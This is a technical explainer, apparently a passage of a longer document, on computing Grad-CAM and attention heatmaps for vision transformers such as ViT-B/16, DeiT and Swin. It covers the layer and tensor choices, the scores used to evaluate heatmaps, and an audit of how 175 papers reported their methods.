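# Class activation maps and attention-based heatmaps for vision transformers

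## Vision transformers, class activation maps and how heatmaps are scored

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "boat" or "tabby cat", without showing how the scores were computed. A heatmap is one attempt to explain them. It is a grid of values over the image, intended to show how much each region mattered to the output. Software usually displays it as a coloured overlay with the high values in red. Developers use heatmaps to investigate mistakes and to catch models that rely on the wrong part of a picture.

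The most common way to draw a heatmap is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a 2016 method for convolutional neural networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. Since 2020, much of computer vision has moved to the vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Transformers lack the internal maps that Grad-CAM needs, so researchers have adapted Grad-CAM, built heatmaps from the transformer's attention weights, or traced the output score backward through the layers. These methods can produce quite different heatmaps for the same model and image, so researchers also need ways to score them.

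### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. It is a transformer, by then the standard architecture for text, changed as little as possible to take image patches instead of words. ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, has 86 million parameters.

Cutting an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224 by 224 image with $P = 16$ gives 196 patches, in 14 rows of 14. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. A learned matrix $E$ turns those numbers into a vector of length $D$, called the patch token. In this model, $D$ also happens to be 768.

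The model then puts one more vector at the front of the list, the class token (written [CLS] in most papers). Its starting value comes from training and is the same for every image; its job is to gather information from the patches. Finally the model adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors, since nothing else in the list records where in the image a patch came from:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

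The list passes through 12 identical blocks, each with its own learned weights. A block has two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$
$$z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only operation in the block that moves information between tokens. MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The terms added at the end of each line are residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. A patch token therefore keeps its earlier content, and attention adds to it. Any heatmap built from attention has to account for this, because part of the information never passes through attention.

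After the twelfth block, the classifier uses only the class token's vector, which a single linear layer in the fine-tuned model maps to a score for each class. The final vectors of the 196 patch tokens go unused, so a patch can affect the scores only through information that reached the class token inside the blocks, either directly or through other patches.

Attention itself works as follows. For every token, the model computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the token by learned matrices. Written for all tokens at once, with the three matrices packed into one:

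$$[q, k, v] = zU_{qkv}, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{SA}(z) = Av$$

The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key measures how well the two match. The softmax function turns each row of these matches into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h})}$$

Token $i$ then receives the average of all the value vectors, weighted by row $i$ of the attention matrix $A$. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$, where $D_h$ is the number of entries in a query or key, stops the dot products from growing with $D_h$, which would push nearly all of the weight onto a few tokens.

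ViT-B/16 does this 12 times in parallel in every block. Each parallel copy, called a head, has its own learned matrices and works with vectors of length 768/12 = 64. The block joins the 12 outputs end to end and mixes them with one more matrix. Across the 12 blocks, one image yields 144 attention matrices, each 197 by 197. In each matrix, the row for the class token contains 196 weights on patches. A weight sets only the share that one token takes from another, and what the token receives also depends on the other token's value vector. This limits what a heatmap of the weights can explain, although people have wanted to use such heatmaps as explanations.

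### Class activation maps

In a convolutional network, each filter in a layer produces a feature map: a grid of numbers, laid out like the image, that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Researchers also call each such map a channel. The idea of turning these maps into an explanation predates Grad-CAM. Class activation mapping, or CAM, applied to networks that average each final feature map over the whole image and feed the averages straight into a linear classifier. Write $F^k_{ij}$ for the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $w^c_k$ for the classifier's weight from map $k$ to class $c$, and $Z$ for the number of positions. The class score is then

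$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} F^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\,\sum_k w^c_k F^k_{ij}$$

Swapping the order of the sums gives the inner sum on the right, which has one value per position. Those values add up (after division by $Z$) to the score, so for this kind of network the heatmap is an exact breakdown of the output. But few networks have this form, and changing a network to fit means retraining it, sometimes with a loss of accuracy.

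Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by replacing the classifier's weights with gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the class score $y^c$, taken before the softmax, would change if one number inside the network changed slightly. Grad-CAM computes the gradient at every position of every feature map in a chosen layer, then averages within each map to get one weight per channel:

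$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k F^k\Big)$$

A layer with two channels might process a photograph of a cat and a dog, with averaged gradients of 0.5 and −0.2 for the class "cat". At a position on the cat's head, where the two maps have the values 4 and 1, the heatmap value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. At a position on the dog, where the values are 1 and 5, the result is −0.5, so the heatmap value is set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because these values probably belong to other categories in the picture; without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. The method is class-specific because choosing "dog" instead changes the gradients and therefore the map.

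In a network of the older CAM type, every position in map $k$ has the same gradient, $w^c_k/Z$, so Grad-CAM produces the CAM heatmap scaled by a constant, with negative values set to zero. In other networks, the averaged gradient is an approximation that treats everything between the chosen layer and the output as linear.

The last convolutional layer is the usual choice because later layers respond to more meaningful things, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers that may follow lose the spatial layout. The resulting map is coarse. For VGG, a convolutional network in common use at the time, it measures 14 by 14, and software enlarges it to the size of the image.

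Grad-CAM relies on two properties of convolutional networks, according to the survey *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026). First, the feature maps have a height and width that correspond to the image. Second, each channel stands for its own visual pattern, so it makes sense to give the whole channel a single weight.

A vision transformer's tokens form a list that starts with a class token, which has no position in the image. The patch tokens stay in order, so a program can rearrange 196 of them into a 14 by 14 grid, the same size as VGG's maps. But the grid positions mean less than they do in a convolutional network, where locality and neighbourhood structure are part of every layer. A ViT's attention layers are global from the start. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already drew on most of the image, so a token's vector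 may soon hold a lot of information from other patches. They also found that the learned position embeddings reproduce the image's rows and columns. The model therefore has spatial information, but it learned this from data, and the architecture does not guarantee that a token still describes its own patch.

The natural substitutes for channels are the 768 coordinates of a token, but Wall and colleagues argue that these lack the clear meaning of convolutional channels. This contrast is less sharp than the first, because it assumes that a late convolutional channel stands for one pattern, an assumption Selvaraju and colleagues took from earlier work on deep networks.

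### Localization and faithfulness

A heatmap can be judged by its localization, meaning how well it overlaps the object that people marked in the image, or by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model used to produce its output. If a classifier identifies boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the water and overlap poorly with the boat.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found such a case in *Analyzing Classifiers*, where they compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that condenses the statistics of many small image regions into one long vector. The two performed fairly similarly on the class "boat", with average precision (a summary of how well a model ranks true boats above other images) of 77% for the network and 71% for the older model. The researchers then drew heatmaps with relevance propagation,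 which passes the output score back through the model by rules meant to keep the total constant. Most of the relevance fell on the boat for the neural network, but on the water underneath for the Fisher vector model. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) later reported that this dependence on water held for almost all samples in the dataset.

A heatmap that outlines the boat would score very well on localization, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the Fisher vector model will treat a boat on a trailer. A heatmap that covers the water would be faithful to the model, yet a comparison with the marked object would count it as a failure. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) similarly objected in *RISE* that a localization score penalizes a heatmap for correctly showing that the model relied on the road beneath a car to classify the image.

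*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts that Jacovi and Goldberg, in research on language models, separated faithfulness from plausibility and argued that researchers often conflate the two. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. A heatmap that closely matches the object tends to be plausible however the model reached its prediction.

Localization is still useful to people who draw heatmaps to find objects, for example to train a segmentation model without hand-drawn outlines, because they want the whole object covered. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, note that researchers have never agreed on whether a heatmap should cover every pixel of the object or only the few places that determine the model's decision.

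Faithfulness is also harder to measure, because nobody has an independent record of what the model used. In the boat example, the evidence about the water came from a heatmap, so Bach and colleagues had to check their method separately. They disturbed image regions in order of relevance and confirmed that the classifier's score fell faster than when they disturbed regions in random order. Most faithfulness scores are versions of that check.

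### The scores

The deletion test, as Petsiuk and colleagues defined it, removes pixels in order of their heatmap scores, highest first, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better. Both results depend on what replaces the missing pixels, because the model still processes a grey or blurred patch as input.

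Positive and negative perturbation, as Chefer and colleagues define them, apply the same idea to a whole set of images and track the model's accuracy instead of the probability of one class. Positive perturbation masks the highest-scoring pixels first, and a low area under the accuracy curve is good. Negative perturbation masks the lowest-scoring pixels first, so accuracy should stay high and a high area is good. Chefer and colleagues compute the area over the range from 10% to 90% of pixels masked, and the heatmap may explain either the predicted class or the correct class.

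Localization scores require annotations instead of altered images. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the simplest one, the pointing game. It uses only the heatmap's highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if that pixel falls on the marked object, which in many studies means anywhere inside a rectangle around it. The score is the number of hits divided by hits plus misses.

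The energy-based pointing game, from *Score-CAM* (2019), uses the whole heatmap. It is the share of the total score that lies inside the object's region $B$:

$$\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B} L^c_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L^c_{ij}}$$

In the original version, $B$ is a rectangle. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) uses the object's exact outline, which is a stricter target. Results from the two versions are not comparable.

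Mean intersection over union measures how well a heatmap outlines the object. Evaluators first turn the heatmap into a binary mask, for instance by keeping every pixel above the heatmap's average. They then divide the area shared by the mask and the marked object by the total area the two cover, which gives 1 for a perfect match, and average these ratios across the benchmark.

Sensitivity to small input changes belongs to neither group. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in a heatmap $\Phi$ when the input $x$ moves by no more than a small distance $r$, with the model $f$ held fixed:

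$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r} \|\Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\|$$

In practice, researchers estimate it from a sample of slightly altered copies of the image. Lower is better, since nearly identical images should get similar explanations. But Yeh and colleagues point out that a heatmap that is the same for every image gets a perfect score, so a low value is meaningful only alongside evidence of faithfulness.

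## Computing Grad-CAM from patch tokens

The usual way to run Grad-CAM on a vision transformer is to arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat the grid as a stack of convolutional feature maps. This variant, token Grad-CAM, keeps the original formula and changes only its input. Researchers often compute it with pytorch-grad-cam (packaged as grad-cam), an open-source library by Jacob Gildenblat and other contributors. For a convolutional network, the library needs a model, an image, an output to explain and a layer to take the feature maps from. For a transformer, it also needs a reshape transform, a short function that turns the list of tokens into a grid.

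### The steps for ViT-B/16

Grad-CAM normally explains the score of one class before the softmax. The pytorch-grad-cam tutorial *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* explains that this is because the softmax makes the classes compete. The probability of "Egyptian cat" can rise just because the score for "remote control" fell, while the "Egyptian cat" score before the softmax depends only on the evidence about the cat.

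For a ViT, grad-cam's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* lists the first layer normalization of the last block as the layer to use. In ViT-B/16 this is $F = \text{LN}(z_{11})$, the normalized input to the attention step of block 12. While the model processes the image, the program saves $F$, a table with 197 rows (one per token) and 768 columns. It then computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to each entry of $F$ and saves the results in a second table of the same size.

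The class token doesn't correspond to a patch of the image, so the program drops its row from both tables. The other 196 rows follow the order of the patches in the image, left to right and top to bottom. The patch in row $u$ and column $v$ is token number $14(u-1)+v$, so token 30 is in the third row, second column. Arranged this way, each of the 768 table columns becomes a 14 by 14 map that serves as a channel.

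The Grad-CAM formula then applies without further changes:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad L^c_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{768} \alpha^c_k F_{ik}\Big)$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of patch token $i$. Neither expression depends on where a patch lies in the grid, so Wall and colleagues compute the 196 scores as a flat list and rearrange only the scores into a grid at the end, with the same result. They stress that this rearrangement is for display and does not imply that the transformer represents the image as a grid.

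Finally, the program enlarges the 14 by 14 map to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales its values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The enlargement usually interpolates between neighbouring cells, which smooths the contours but adds no detail finer than a 16-pixel patch. The rescaling removes the absolute size of the scores, so the strongest patch appears red whether its score was 40 or 0.04, and colours cannot be compared between heatmaps.

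### An example with four patches

A toy model with four patches and two channels is small enough to work through by hand:

| Patch | Activations | Gradients | Weighted sum | Heatmap value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top left) | (2, 0) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 (top right) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 (bottom left) | (0, 2) | (0.2, −0.2) | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 (bottom right) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | −0.1 | 0 |

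Each channel's weight is its average gradient, which is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/4 = 0.2 for the first channel and (−0.2 + 0 − 0.2 + 0)/4 = −0.1 for the second. Patch 1 scores 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.4 and patch 2 scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The other two scores are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. After rescaling, the four values are 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.

Patch 4 has a gradient of zero, so a small change to its vector would not alter the class score. It still gets a weighted sum of −0.1, because every patch shares the same two weights. If its activations had been (2, 0), with the gradients unchanged, its heatmap value would have been 0.4, equal to that of patch 1. Token Grad-CAM thus scores a patch by how well its vector matches a pattern that raises the class score on average, which can differ from the patch's own influence.

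### Why the last block's output gives an empty map

The ViT counterpart of the last convolutional layer would be the output of the last block, but there the method fails completely. The classifier in ViT-B/16 computes

$$y^c = w_c \cdot \text{LN}(z_{12}^0) + b_c$$

where $z_{12}^0$ is the class token's vector after block 12, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the classifier's weights and bias for class $c$. The patch vectors $z_{12}^1, \dots, z_{12}^{196}$ do not appear in this formula. Changing any of them leaves the score as it was, so

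$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial z_{12}^i} = 0 \quad \text{for every patch } i.$$

The 768 channel weights are averages of these zeros, so every weight and every heatmap value is zero, whatever the image contains. In the toy example, all four gradient pairs would be (0, 0).

The same holds at every point after the attention step of block 12, because patches cannot affect the class token through the remaining operations. So Wall and colleagues observed nearly blank maps when they applied patch-averaged gradients to the final layer of a ViT-B/16. Rescaling an all-zero map divides zero by zero unless the software guards against it, so this step can hide the failure or turn it into an error.

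The error is easy to make because the pytorch-grad-cam tutorial generally advises taking the latest layer before the pooling or the classifier, which in a class-token ViT is the layer with no gradient. The tutorial's own ViT example avoids the problem by using the output of the second-to-last block. The documentation for MMPretrain, an image-classification toolkit that uses the same library, explicitly warns about the error in *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*.

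### Why the last block's input works

One step earlier, the patches can still affect the score, because the class token has yet to collect information from them in the last attention step. Let $x_j$ be the vector of token $j$ in $F$, with $j = 0$ for the class token. In one attention head, the class token receives

$$o = \sum_{j=0}^{196} a_j v_j, \qquad k_j = x_jW_K, \quad v_j = x_jW_V$$

where $a_j$ is the class token's attention weight on token $j$, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the head's learned matrices for keys and values. A patch affects $o$ in two ways. Its key helps to set how much attention it gets, and its value is the content that it passes on. Its query has no effect on the score, since a patch's query only determines what that patch receives, and the classifier ignores the result.

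Write $g$ for the gradient of the score with respect to $o$, and $q_0$ for the class token's query. The chain rule gives, for one head and one patch,

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_j} = a_j\left[\,W_V\,g \;+\; \frac{g\cdot(v_j - o)}{\sqrt{D_h}}\,W_K\,q_0\right]$$

The first term is the gradient through the value, and the second is the gradient through the key. The full gradient is the sum over the 12 heads. It is generally nonzero, which is why the recipe works. Each head's contribution is proportional to $a_j$, the attention weight from the class token to the patch, so a patch that gets very little attention in every head has almost no gradient.

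Grad-CAM then averages over the patches, and most of that information disappears. The attention weights sum to one, and the differences $v_j - o$, weighted by attention, sum to zero over all 197 tokens. With $N = 196$, the head's contribution to the channel weights simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[(1-a_0)\,W_V\,g \;-\; a_0\,\frac{g\cdot(v_0 - o)}{\sqrt{D_h}}\,W_K\,q_0\right]$$

The heatmap no longer depends directly on the individual weights $a_1, \dots, a_{196}$, although they still influence $o$ and $g$. A patch that the class token barely attended to can therefore appear red if its vector resembles the vectors that raise the score, as with patch 4, whose activations are (2, 0). This may help when the aim is to cover a whole object, since its patches often have similar vectors, but it makes it harder to tell which of those patches the model used.

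The heatmap also leaves out what the patches contributed to the class token before the last block, because the gradient at this layer covers only their contribution in that block. By the time block 12 begins, the class token has gathered information from the patches in 11 earlier blocks, and a residual connection carries that information past the last attention step. This information is in the class token's row, which the program has dropped, so it doesn't count toward the patches in the heatmap.

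For ViT, the pytorch-grad-cam tutorial uses the second-to-last block's output, which is the same set of vectors before normalization. Its gradients are non-zero for the same reason, but the two heatmaps may differ because normalization rescales each token by a different amount.

### Classifiers that average the patch tokens

The gradient is zero because the classifier relies on the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried classifying the average of the final patch tokens, which worked about as well once they adjusted the learning rate. Among later designs, CeiT and T2T-ViT use a class token, while CPVT and the Swin Transformer use averaging, according to *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025).

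With averaging, every final patch token affects the score. Write $h_i$ for the final vector of patch $i$, after any last normalization. Then

$$y^c = w_c\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N h_i + b_c, \qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_i} = \frac{w_c}{N}$$

Grad-CAM therefore reduces to CAM's exact breakdown of the score, with negative values removed, as it does in the convolutional networks that CAM was designed for. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) uses this property to apply the trained classifier to each position separately, which gives a breakdown for all classes at once.

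The arithmetic of this last step is exact, but a token may describe more than its own part of the image. Karjauv tested a Swin classifier on ImageNet and checked the class predicted at each grid position. In 89.2% of images, the model assigned the correct class to at least one background position. When Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to 35.8%, which suggests that much of the evidence in the background had come from the object through attention. A heatmap can therefore break the score down correctly by token and still highlight a place where the object is absent.

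Some methods apply classifier weights to the final patch tokens without computing gradients. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) does this for the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It discards the class token, rearranges the patch tokens and multiplies each one by the weights of the chosen class. If the classifier averages the patch tokens, the result is again the CAM breakdown. If the classifier uses only the class token, the map's values are not parts of the score, because the classifier never processed the patch tokens. Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the last layer's other tokens as untrained in this case. Training does shape the weights that produce them, but the loss is not computed from the tokens themselves. The map can still look plausible, so the problem is harder to notice than when a gradient map comes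 out empty.

A third kind of classifier input comes from attention pooling. SigLIP, another model for matching images and text, uses it in place of a class token. *LeGrad* (2025) describes a learned query that attends to the final patch tokens and takes a weighted average of their values. Because the final patch tokens supply the keys and values for this additional attention step, they have non-zero gradients.

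### Extra tokens

*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord et al., 2020) introduced DeiT as a ViT that needs less training data. One version of DeiT has a second extra token, the distillation token, which learns during training to reproduce the labels that a teacher network assigns to the images. At 224 by 224 pixels, this version has 198 tokens, and a program must drop both extra tokens to obtain the 14 by 14 grid. Dropping only one leaves 197 tokens, which don't fit the grid, so the usual code stops with an error.

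With a distillation token, there is also a choice of which output to explain. The class token and the distillation token each have their own linear classifier, and Touvron and colleagues add the two softmax outputs to make a prediction. A heatmap for one classifier's score before the softmax leaves out the other classifier. Using the sum explains the actual prediction, but it brings back the competition between classes that using a score before the softmax avoids. The gradients at the final patch tokens are still zero either way, because neither classifier uses those tokens.

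Some models also have register tokens so that they can store information about the whole image there instead of in patch tokens, as *Register and [CLS] tokens induce a decoupling of local and global features* explains. Register tokens have no location either, so the reshape transform must remove them. MMPretrain handles this with a setting for the number of extra tokens, and most of its transformer models supply that number automatically.

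Knowing how many tokens to drop is not always enough, because their positions matter too. Suppose a ViT-B/16 has four registers at the end of its token sequence, and a program drops the first five tokens as if the class token and registers all came first. It keeps 196 tokens and runs without an error, but the first four patches are missing, every remaining patch score appears four cells too early, and the last four cells show registers.

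### Swin and other grid sizes

The Swin Transformer (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) has no extra tokens, but its token grid shrinks through the network. It starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which gives 56 by 56 tokens for a 224-pixel image. Between stages, the model merges each two-by-two group of neighbouring tokens into one. Three rounds of merging reduce the grid to 28 by 28, then 14 by 14, then 7 by 7. The reshape transform keeps all 49 final tokens, each of which corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The heatmap has a quarter as many cells as the one for ViT-B/16.

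For most of the network, Swin limits attention to windows of 7 by 7 tokens and shifts the windows between blocks. At this image size, one window covers the whole final grid, so every token in the last stage can attend to every other. The coarse grid therefore does not prevent the mixing that Karjauv observed.

The documentation offers two layers for Swin. The general list in grad-cam gives the first normalization of the last block, as for ViT, while the pytorch-grad-cam tutorial and the MMPretrain instructions use the final normalization after all the blocks. Both layers have non-zero gradients, because Swin's classifier applies a layer normalization and then averages the tokens, as *Relaxed Attention for Transformer Models* (2022) describes. But judging by the block equations in Liu and colleagues, the final normalization is the better choice. As in a ViT block, the normalized vectors feed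 only the attention step, while the residual connection carries the unnormalized vectors forward. A gradient recorded at the block's first normalization therefore leaves out the residual route. This doesn't matter in a class-token ViT, because a patch can reach the class token only through attention, but in Swin each token also reaches the average along its own residual connection. The final normalization comes after both routes have joined, and the heatmap computed there is the exact CAM breakdown.

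Not every hierarchical transformer uses averaging. CvT also shrinks its grid in stages, but the tutorial's recipe for it is much like the one for ViT. It drops a class token and uses the second-to-last layer of the final stage.

Other image sizes change only the dimensions of the grid. A ViT keeps its patch size when the image grows, so ViT-B/16 has 24 by 24 patches at 384 pixels. The tutorial's ViT example uses 32-pixel patches at that resolution, which gives a 12 by 12 grid of 144 patch tokens. For models that accept images of any shape, the reshape transform has to compute the grid from the image. pytorch-grad-cam divides the height and width by 32 for Swin and for SegFormer, another hierarchical transformer, and by 16 for CvT.

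Height and width must also be in the right order. An image 480 pixels high and 640 wide gives Swin a final grid of 15 rows and 20 columns, or 300 tokens. Swapping the two numbers gives 20 rows of 15, which is also 300 tokens, so the program raises no error, but most of the scores end up in the wrong part of the image.

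## How layer, tensor and weighting choices change a Grad-CAM map

Researchers using token Grad-CAM must choose a transformer block, a tensor within it, and a way to turn gradients into weights. Each block computes several tensors, or arrays of numbers, that could take the place of feature maps, and ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks. Wall and colleagues catalogued these options and then read 175 papers to find out how often researchers state which ones they used.

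### Six tensors in each block

The catalogue lists six tensors per block, shown here in the order the block computes them. The last column assumes a classifier that uses only the class token.

| Tensor | Size in ViT-B/16 | Content of a patch's row | Gradient at the patches' rows in block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized input | 197 × 768 | The token as it enters the attention step | Nonzero |
| Attention matrix | 197 × 197 per head | The share the patch takes from each token | Zero (nonzero in the class token's row) |
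| Head output | 197 × 64 per head | What the patch receives in that head | Zero |
| Second normalization | 197 × 768 | The token as it enters the feed-forward network | Zero |
| Feed-forward output | 197 × 768 | What the network adds to the token | Zero |
| Block output | 197 × 768 | The complete vector passed to the next block | Zero |

The usual recipe computes the map from a block's normalized input. The gradient at that tensor leaves out the residual route around the block's attention step. This is harmless in block 12 but not in block 6, because a patch's vector can bypass block 6's attention step and still reach the class token later, for example in block 9. A map computed from the output of block 5 includes that route, even though that output and block 6's normalized input differ only by normalization.

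The attention matrix has no channels, so the simplest version of Grad-CAM treats each head as a channel. It keeps the class token's row, with one weight per patch, and uses the gradients to weight each of the 12 heads. A high value means the class token attended strongly to the patch in heads where more attention to the patches tends to raise the class score.

In a head-output map, each patch's row describes what that patch has just collected from the whole image, so a red square can mark a patch that received useful content from elsewhere. Wall and colleagues also list the class token's row as a candidate, but it cannot form a grid because its 64 numbers per head do not correspond to patches.

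The last two tensors are closely related. Write $m_\ell$ for the feed-forward output of block $\ell$. The block output is $z_\ell = z'_\ell + m_\ell$, so a small change to $m_\ell$ affects the score exactly as much as the same change to $z_\ell$. The two tensors have the same gradients and the same channel weights $\alpha$, and for patch $i$, before the ReLU,

$$\alpha\cdot z_\ell^i \;=\; \alpha\cdot z'^{\,i}_\ell \;+\; \alpha\cdot m_\ell^i$$

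The block-output map is the feed-forward map plus a term for what the token contained before the feed-forward layer. If that term is −0.5 for a patch and the feed-forward term is 0.3, the patch has a value of 0.3 in the feed-forward map but is blank in the block-output map because the sum is negative.

Wall and colleagues describe the normalized input as free of context from other patches. Normalization itself adds no such context, but they also warn that repeated attention erodes locality. In block 1, a patch's vector depends only on its own 256 pixels and its position. From block 2 on, the vector at each grid position also includes information from other patches. Choosing an earlier block keeps the evidence more local, but Grad-CAM's linear approximation then has to cover many more layers.

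### Patch gradients or the class token's gradient

The usual channel weights average the gradient over the patches. The alternative takes the gradient at the class token alone:

$$\hat\alpha^c_k = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{0k}}$$

The map still displays the patches' activations, but a patch now scores highly if moving the class token in the direction of the patch's vector would raise the class score. At the output of block 12, the direction that raises the score fastest is the classifier's weight vector for the class, adjusted for the final layer normalization. The map is no longer blank there, but it shows only which patches resemble the class, as do other maps that apply classifier weights to patch tokens that the classifier doesn't use.

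The two weightings can highlight opposite parts of an image. In the earlier example with four patches, the averaged weights of 0.2 and −0.1 gave heatmap values of 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0. If the class token's gradient is (−0.1, 0.2), using it as the weights instead gives 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, which highlights the bottom of the image rather than the top.

A coding error can also produce the class-token version. Suppose a program reads one of the token tensors after the last attention step and averages the gradients over all 197 tokens before dropping the class token. The 196 patch gradients are zero, so the average equals the class token's gradient divided by 197. Rescaling removes this constant factor, so the map is identical to the one with class-token weights.

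### Combining the heads

For the attention matrix and the head output, the program must also combine 12 heads. Let $s_i^h$ be the weighted sum for patch $i$ in head $h$. The program can add the heads and then remove negative values, or remove negative values in each head and then add:

$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h s_i^h\Big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_h \text{ReLU}\big(s_i^h\big)$$

If a patch has a value of 0.5 in one head and −0.4 in another, summing the heads before removing negative values gives 0.1, while removing negative values first gives 0.5. The first order gives the net evidence. The second counts only positive contributions, so its values are never lower. With attention matrices, the second order discards every head with a negative gradient-derived weight, because attention weights are always positive and the sign of a head's contribution therefore comes entirely from that gradient-derived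 weight.

### One terrier, more than 100 maps

Wall and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k and one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the model classified correctly. They drew maps from all six tensors in each block with both weightings, and added the class token's raw attention averaged over the heads. Six tensors, 12 blocks and two weightings give 144 combinations, and raw attention adds 12 more, before counting the two ways of combining heads. Even without the blank maps, well over 100 could be called "the Grad-CAM map" of this image and class.

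Some maps concentrated on the object, a dog. Others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost inverted, with low values where the dog was. Intermediate layers often gave a more plausible outline than the last one. One likely reason is that a gradient taken at an intermediate block covers several of the attention steps through which information from the patches reaches the class token.

The demonstration uses a single image and no scores, so it shows that the maps vary but not which of them are faithful. "More plausible" means only that a map seems, by eye, to localize the object better. The variation matters because a researcher can try a few settings and publish the map that highlights the dog, and readers cannot tell that it was chosen for its looks.

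### How 175 papers reported their maps

For the audit, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on April 17, 2026 for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those available from the Computer Vision Foundation's open archive, the NeurIPS proceedings or the journal *IEEE Access*, which left about 550 candidates. They screened these manually and read all 175 that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer. They defined Grad-CAM and vision transformers broadly, including variants such as Score-CAM and models such as Swin and CLIP.

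| Basis given for using the method on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Citations only to methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification, or explicit use of earlier work that adapted the method | 26 |
| A citation to such work, without stating that the paper used its method | 18 |
| A citation only to the pytorch-grad-cam code | 17 |
| No citation | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 introduced, or described in enough detail, an adaptation of their own, and the other 13 adopted one of those. Eight adopted the one from ALBEF, a model for images and text, while nine of the 13 adaptations had no adopters. Six of the adaptations use token vectors, as token Grad-CAM does. The other seven use attention maps, and often multiply each attention weight by its own gradient instead of computing channel weights.

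Five of these 13 better-documented methods still do not identify the exact tensor. One of them is SE-ViT, a transformer for classifying lung nodules. Its developers averaged the gradient over each patch's channels, which gives one weight per patch instead of one per channel, and then defined the map as the ReLU of the weighted sum of all the patch vectors. As written, that sum has one value per channel and none per patch, so some further step must have produced the heatmap.

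The count of 101 is based on what researchers wrote, and Wall and colleagues acknowledge that some may have run a well-defined program without describing it. A missing citation doesn't make a map wrong. The three sources leave out most medical journals, and sorting the papers took judgement where descriptions were vague. Still, a reader who has only the citation to the original Grad-CAM paper cannot tell which of the variants in the terrier demonstration a paper used.

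How much this matters depends on how the map is used. In 135 of the 175 papers, it was only an illustration. Another 23 used it within a method, for instance to decide which patches to mask, and 17 used it for measurement or evaluation. In those 40 papers, a different tensor could change the results as well as a figure.

### A map that should have been blank

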